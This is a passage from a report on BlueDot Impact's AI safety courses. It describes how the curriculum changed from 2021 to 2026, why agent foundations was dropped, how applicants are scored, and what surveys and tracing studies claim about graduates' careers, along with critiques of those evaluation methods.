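- Constrain what dangerous models can do.
- Withstand attacks that use AI, for example through better biosecurity.
- Adapt the economy and society to a world with AGI.

This list helps people with different skills, such as biologists and treaty negotiators, see where they might fit in. But it doesn't settle the experts' disagreement, because a strict version of the first layer would give governments the power that some experts feared. BlueDot accepted that people would argue about how strong each layer should be. The layers may also be less independent than a reactor's, because competition between AI companies could weaken several at once.

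The plan had three levels. Anyone could start with a two-hour introduction, then take one of four foundational courses, in AGI strategy, governance, technical safety or defensive engineering. Advanced courses would follow. BlueDot intended to hire specialists to design and run each subject. By July 2026 it offered the introduction and every foundational course except defensive engineering, along with biosecurity and the project sprint.

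### AGI Strategy in 2026

AGI Strategy covers the race between companies, the causes of AI progress, the possible harms, strategies for avoiding them, and what participants might do next. In the last unit, participants choose a focus, study one area in more depth and write a plan using a template Erwan wrote. According to BlueDot Impact, a March 2026 version set aside 70 minutes for planning and another two hours for optional advice.

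The fourth unit, on strategy, shows how the readings fit together. AI Safety Montréal's list of core readings for autumn 2026 starts with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for getting through the transition to AGI. Rohin Shah and colleagues then set out a technical approach to safety, while Evan Hubinger, who led one of the pilot cohorts in 2021, argues that alignment is still hard and unsolved. Eli Lifland compares Plan A with other plans. Tom Davidson criticises it, as does Richard Ngo, who used to choose the course's readings. After reading the case for the plan and the objections to it, participants write their own assessment.

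This unit covered a different topic half a year earlier. The table compares BlueDot Impact's March 2026 outline with its September outline.

| Unit | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing to a Better Future | The Race to AGI |
| 2 | Drivers of AI Progress | Drivers of AI Progress |
| 3 | Pathways to Harm, with options on concentrated power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and infrastructure collapse | Pathways to Harm, with sections on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse |
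| 4 | Defence in Depth | Strategies for the AGI Transition |
| 5 | Start Contributing | Start Contributing |

The five layers of 2025 had shrunk to three by March and disappeared from the outline by September. Gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles, no longer had its own section. The first unit had gained a case study of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The core readings that AI Safety Montréal lists for November include none of the three main readings on the race to AGI in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, from April.

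Some older readings are still in use. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* was in the spring version of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* and is still there. Paul Christiano's 2019 *What failure looks like* has moved from the optional readings to the core ones. The basic arguments about why AI could be dangerous have held up fairly well, but proposals for what to do about it go out of date much faster. Five of the seven core readings listed for the strategy unit were published in 2026.

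Frequent revision keeps the course relevant but makes one round hard to compare with the next. Two people who took AGI Strategy six months apart may have spent much of it on different questions.

### The loss of agent foundations

Agent foundations is theoretical research, drawing on mathematics and philosophy, into what an agent is and how very capable ones would behave. In early 2023 participants could choose it for week 7 instead of governance, according to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. BlueDot Impact later dropped it. Its *Technical AI Safety* course now lists alignment and learning from human feedback, interpretability, evaluations, control and scalable oversight, which all mainly involve experiments on today's kinds of AI.

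Critics on online forums complained that the course had become a route into experimental work at AI companies, and that beginners would not learn that another approach existed. A facilitator on the June 2024 course worried that the techniques it taught did not help people address the fundamental problems of alignment. One person who wanted more theory, and was considering a separate course on it, still called BlueDot's decision reasonable, because there might be little time left for theory to become useful and most beginners would get little from a week of it.

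BlueDot Impact does not seem to have answered the critics directly. In a guide to topics missing from its 2024 alignment course, it explained that eight part-time weeks could not cover everything. It briefly introduced agent foundations, which it called in some ways "the basic science of alignment", and acknowledged that future AI might not resemble today's systems.

BlueDot didn't have time to cover everything, but that doesn't explain why it left out this topic in particular. A better defence is that most jobs and fellowships open to its graduates involve experimental work. Still, the critics have a point about what beginners see. A short mention in the core readings would take a few minutes, whereas a guide to extra topics may go mostly unread if it attracts no more interest than the optional resources Jones counted in March 2024.

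## Who is admitted and what participants go on to do

Anyone can read BlueDot's curriculum, but only accepted applicants get a cohort and a facilitator. This selection also affects how to interpret the results, because a course that admits people already on their way into AI safety will have graduates in AI safety even if it teaches them nothing.

### From open questions to scored answers

Erwan advertised the summer 2021 round on AI safety mailing lists and through effective altruism groups, so most applicants had probably already encountered the main arguments. The vague questions that made it harder to match participants into cohorts also affected admissions. Erwan acknowledged that his decisions were inconsistent and that he had probably rejected good applicants for being terse. He encouraged rejected applicants to reapply.

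Just under two-thirds of applicants got in. Among those who answered the final survey, the median age was 24, and 82% were male, about the same share as among US computer science graduates. Erwan added optional demographic questions to the next form, which could help show whether the imbalance came from the applicants or from the selection.

For the 2022 course, applicants supplied a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience in AI safety and their career plans. Two people spent two weeks evaluating the 450 applications. By 2024, BlueDot Impact had automated the evaluation, using set criteria.

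Jones (2024) explains in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that each application was scored on several measures, then graded on a five-step scale from "strong no" to "strong yes" using those scores and some subjective human judgement. Staff usually accepted applicants with either "yes" grade and some rated "neutral". Most decisions were still based on three open questions, but the team now put a lot of work into rating the answers consistently.

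### Picking the most promising applicants

In 2021 Erwan was unsure whether to teach as many people as possible, perhaps more than a thousand a year, or to concentrate on those most likely to contribute to AI safety research. He wasn't certain that anyone could identify those people. He also wondered whether having many more people understand the arguments would bring other benefits.

Jones's figures from March 2024 suggest that Erwan was right to doubt it. Jones compared participants whose applications had earned a "strong yes" with everyone else on the course.

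| Result | "Strong yes" applicants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator singled them out as promising | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in facilitators' recommendations was statistically significant. Jones suspected that two effects were cancelling each other out. The top applicants were often keener, but they were also busier, and some saw no need for a project because their jobs already involved similar work.

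The comparison covers only admitted applicants, so it can't show how well the ratings separated them from rejected ones. But Jones looked up a few rejected applicants and found that some had since entered AI safety or were seriously trying to. He thought BlueDot should probably have accepted them.

Applicants rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its strong participants. Jones took this as a sign that the ratings had some predictive power, but the gap is partly a result of his definitions. He automatically counted everyone with a "strong yes" as a strong participant, so the neutral group would have been underrepresented even if the ratings had no predictive power.

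Career stage was more informative. PhD students were the most likely to produce a high-quality project (27%), while postdocs and professors were the least likely (6%). Professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, undergraduates 5.9 and high-school students 4.5, even though BlueDot had been very selective in admitting high-school students. Jones decided to start favouring PhD students and to keep favouring professionals.

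He decided against selecting applicants by country, although 94% of strong participants came from countries with an average income above $20,000 per person, compared with 81% of the others. Selecting by country seemed unfair to him, and he thought the gap might reflect problems BlueDot could address directly, such as bad internet connections.

### Growing and becoming choosier

BlueDot debated the choice that Erwan had posed, which was whether admissions should mainly avoid rejecting good applicants or avoid accepting unsuitable ones. Jones said that BlueDot had never really had the choice, because the number of facilitators usually limited the number of places. Teaching Fellows loosened that limit.

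BlueDot Impact has since pursued both aims. It wants the number of people working full-time on AI safety to rise from about 2,000 to 100,000 by 2030. Yet Li-Lian Ang wrote in BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* that the organization rejects more than half of the applications to its AGI Strategy course. In 2022 it offered places to 76% of applicants. Standards may not have risen as much as this suggests, since a better-known course also attracts more unsuitable applicants.

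BlueDot Impact says its AGI Strategy course is for experts in fields such as policy, security or engineering who want to redirect their skills, people heading for technical or governance jobs, and newcomers determined to have a large impact. BlueDot has also sought entrepreneurs, and about two months after the course opened, it had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million.

The course page tells applicants that BlueDot doesn't care about their CVs, while Ang says only that a CV is not enough. She looks for people who are already doing something, such as writing, building things or applying for jobs, and whose plans are more specific than "apply for fellowships". Applicants should also have a reason to take the course now and expect to act on it within six months. An earlier guide from BlueDot Impact put more emphasis on what people were willing to do. It asked whether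 they cared about making a difference and would take a leap, such as changing careers.

Ang adds that BlueDot has rejected many people with impressive CVs who wrote three-word applications. In 2021 Erwan regretted losing terse applicants, but by 2026 BlueDot treated terseness as a reason to reject someone. BlueDot now tells applicants what it wants to read, which makes this fairer. Ang's reason is that an application shows how someone will behave in a live discussion. Jones's figures offer little support for this, since the top-rated applicants attended no more reliably than the rest. But attendance is a poor measure of how well people contribute, and BlueDot has since changed the application form.

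### What participants reported in 2021

The 83 people who answered the 2021 survey put their chance of pursuing an AI safety career at 68.0% on average. They recalled that it had been 57.5% before the course.

Asking for both figures afterwards avoided the exaggeration that Erwan feared on application forms, but introduced another bias because people had to recall what they used to think. Someone who enjoyed the course may remember having been less sure beforehand than they were. The other 85 participants didn't answer. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise across the whole group would have been about 5 percentage points instead of 10.5.

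About half of respondents (49%) had not changed their view of the risks of AI. Among the rest, far more had become more worried than less worried. Those who had become more worried mentioned the many ways AI could go wrong, the lack of concrete paths to safety and how few people were working on the problem. Those who had become less worried felt they understood the situation better and had noticed how much researchers disagreed.

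A survey like this can show whether participants believed the course had changed their minds, and in which direction, but not what they did next. The starting figure was 57.5%, so the average respondent already thought an AI safety career more likely than not.

A rise in that figure isn't always a good result either. Erwan thought many participants might do more good working on other problems. One participant had considered AI safety on and off for five years and came away much more certain that it was the wrong career for them, which would count as a failure if success were measured only by the number of AI safety careers.

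### Tracing the 2022 participants

Erwan's later study of the 2022 course, published by BlueDot Impact, looked at what participants went on to do. He and his colleagues judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 people offered places had already been working on AI safety. They then searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent former participants a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people were by then working on AI safety roughly full-time, 105 more than at the start. BlueDot gives the 123 as 37% of the 342, but it is 36%.

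Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had written on their forms that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. Erwan says the course helped them find good jobs sooner and do more in them, but he doesn't say how much sooner.

The remaining 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. Erwan compared their forms with their later careers and survey answers, and believed that most of them would not have been in the field without the course. In his conclusion, he made this claim about all 20.

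Erwan put the cost at roughly £440 a student but did not work out a cost per career. For 342 students, the total is about £150,000, which is about £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers or £7,500 for each of the 20 people he credited to the course. If "most" meant 15 people, the £7,500 would rise to about £10,000. These are rough calculations from his figures, and he doesn't explain what the £440 covers.

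Even £10,000 per career change would be cheap compared with the grants of $20,000 to $200,000 that BlueDot Impact now offers individuals to leave their jobs and move into the field. So the important uncertainty is whether the course caused about 20 people to change career.

### Would they have got there anyway?

The study had no comparison group, and a lot changed between January 2022 and January 2024. ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation, and Erwan wrote that there were far more opportunities in AI safety than before. If the 2022 participants were about as young as those of 2021, many would have been finishing degrees and looking for their first serious job then. Some people with no plans in 2022 would surely have found AI safety on their own.

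Jones thought BlueDot should have taken the rejected applicants he looked up from a later round, but they also show that some people get into the field, or close to it, without a place on the course.

BlueDot's own staff decided what counted as AI safety work and who would have entered the field anyway, and they had reason to hope for a high number. They did not publish how many people answered the survey. For 2022 they relied on the application, so anyone who had left existing AI safety work off the form could later look like a newcomer. They had more sources for 2024.

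The estimate of 20 could also be too low. Many people with tentative plans never carry them out, and some of the 85 might have given up without the course. The count also leaves out people who use what they learned in a job outside the field. Jones mentions a participant in national security who did a project at work and couldn't share it.

Jamie Bernardi, who ran the 2022 course with Erwan, was more pessimistic about measuring a course's effect. He wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so its organisers will never know which steps participants would have taken without it. That is a little too strong, since a good comparison group could give a rough answer, but the concern is fair for a study that follows only the people who were admitted.

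It also raises a problem for the current admissions policy. The 20 people for whom Erwan gives the course most credit had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. Ang's criteria favour applicants more like the 85, who already had a direction. Admitting them will probably increase the share of graduates who end up in AI safety, but it could reduce the share who are there because of the course.

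Readers of a public forum where Erwan shared the study objected to its title, which described the 5% and 37% as people "having an impact". One reader pointed out that people can have an impact in many ways outside AI safety, and that the study had only counted people working in the field. The same reader liked the course but found the post's marketing tone hard to trust. BlueDot changed the title to refer to people "working on AI safety", which is accurate, but the study did not measure how much good that work does.

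### Later claims and a better test

In its 2023 report, BlueDot Impact illustrated the value of its courses with comments from satisfied students. In November 2026, it stated on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. The page did not define an impactful role or explain which graduates BlueDot had counted and how it had followed them up.

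The 25% figure probably covers only some of BlueDot's graduates, or else "impactful roles" includes many jobs outside AI safety, such as work on biosecurity. A quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 or more alumni would be at least 2,500 people. When BlueDot Impact introduced a podcast interview with Erwan in October 2026, it quoted an estimate that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well, so its graduates would make up roughly the whole field. Nobody can compare the 25% with the 36% from 2022 without knowing which graduates and jobs it counts.

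Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, singled out BlueDot's 25% figure as an example of a well-funded organisation sharing few details.

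She proposed comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. The two groups should be similar, so a later difference in their careers would probably come from the programme. Programmes already have the application scores and could check public profiles to see who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. They would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data this way.

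Most of the programmes are too small to do this alone, but BlueDot has thousands of applicants. In 2024 it also accepted some people rated "neutral" and rejected others, which is close to the comparison she has in mind. Rejected applicants can read the curriculum online or apply again, which complicates the comparison. The result would therefore show what a cohort and facilitator add to the free readings, which is arguably what BlueDot most needs to know.

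Commenters objected that a few exceptional participants may account for most of a programme's impact, and that these participants are far from the admission cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, and a study of borderline applicants can't resolve the disagreement.

It also would not show whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. If so, the course has changed who works in AI safety without adding to the work done. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else they considered and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.
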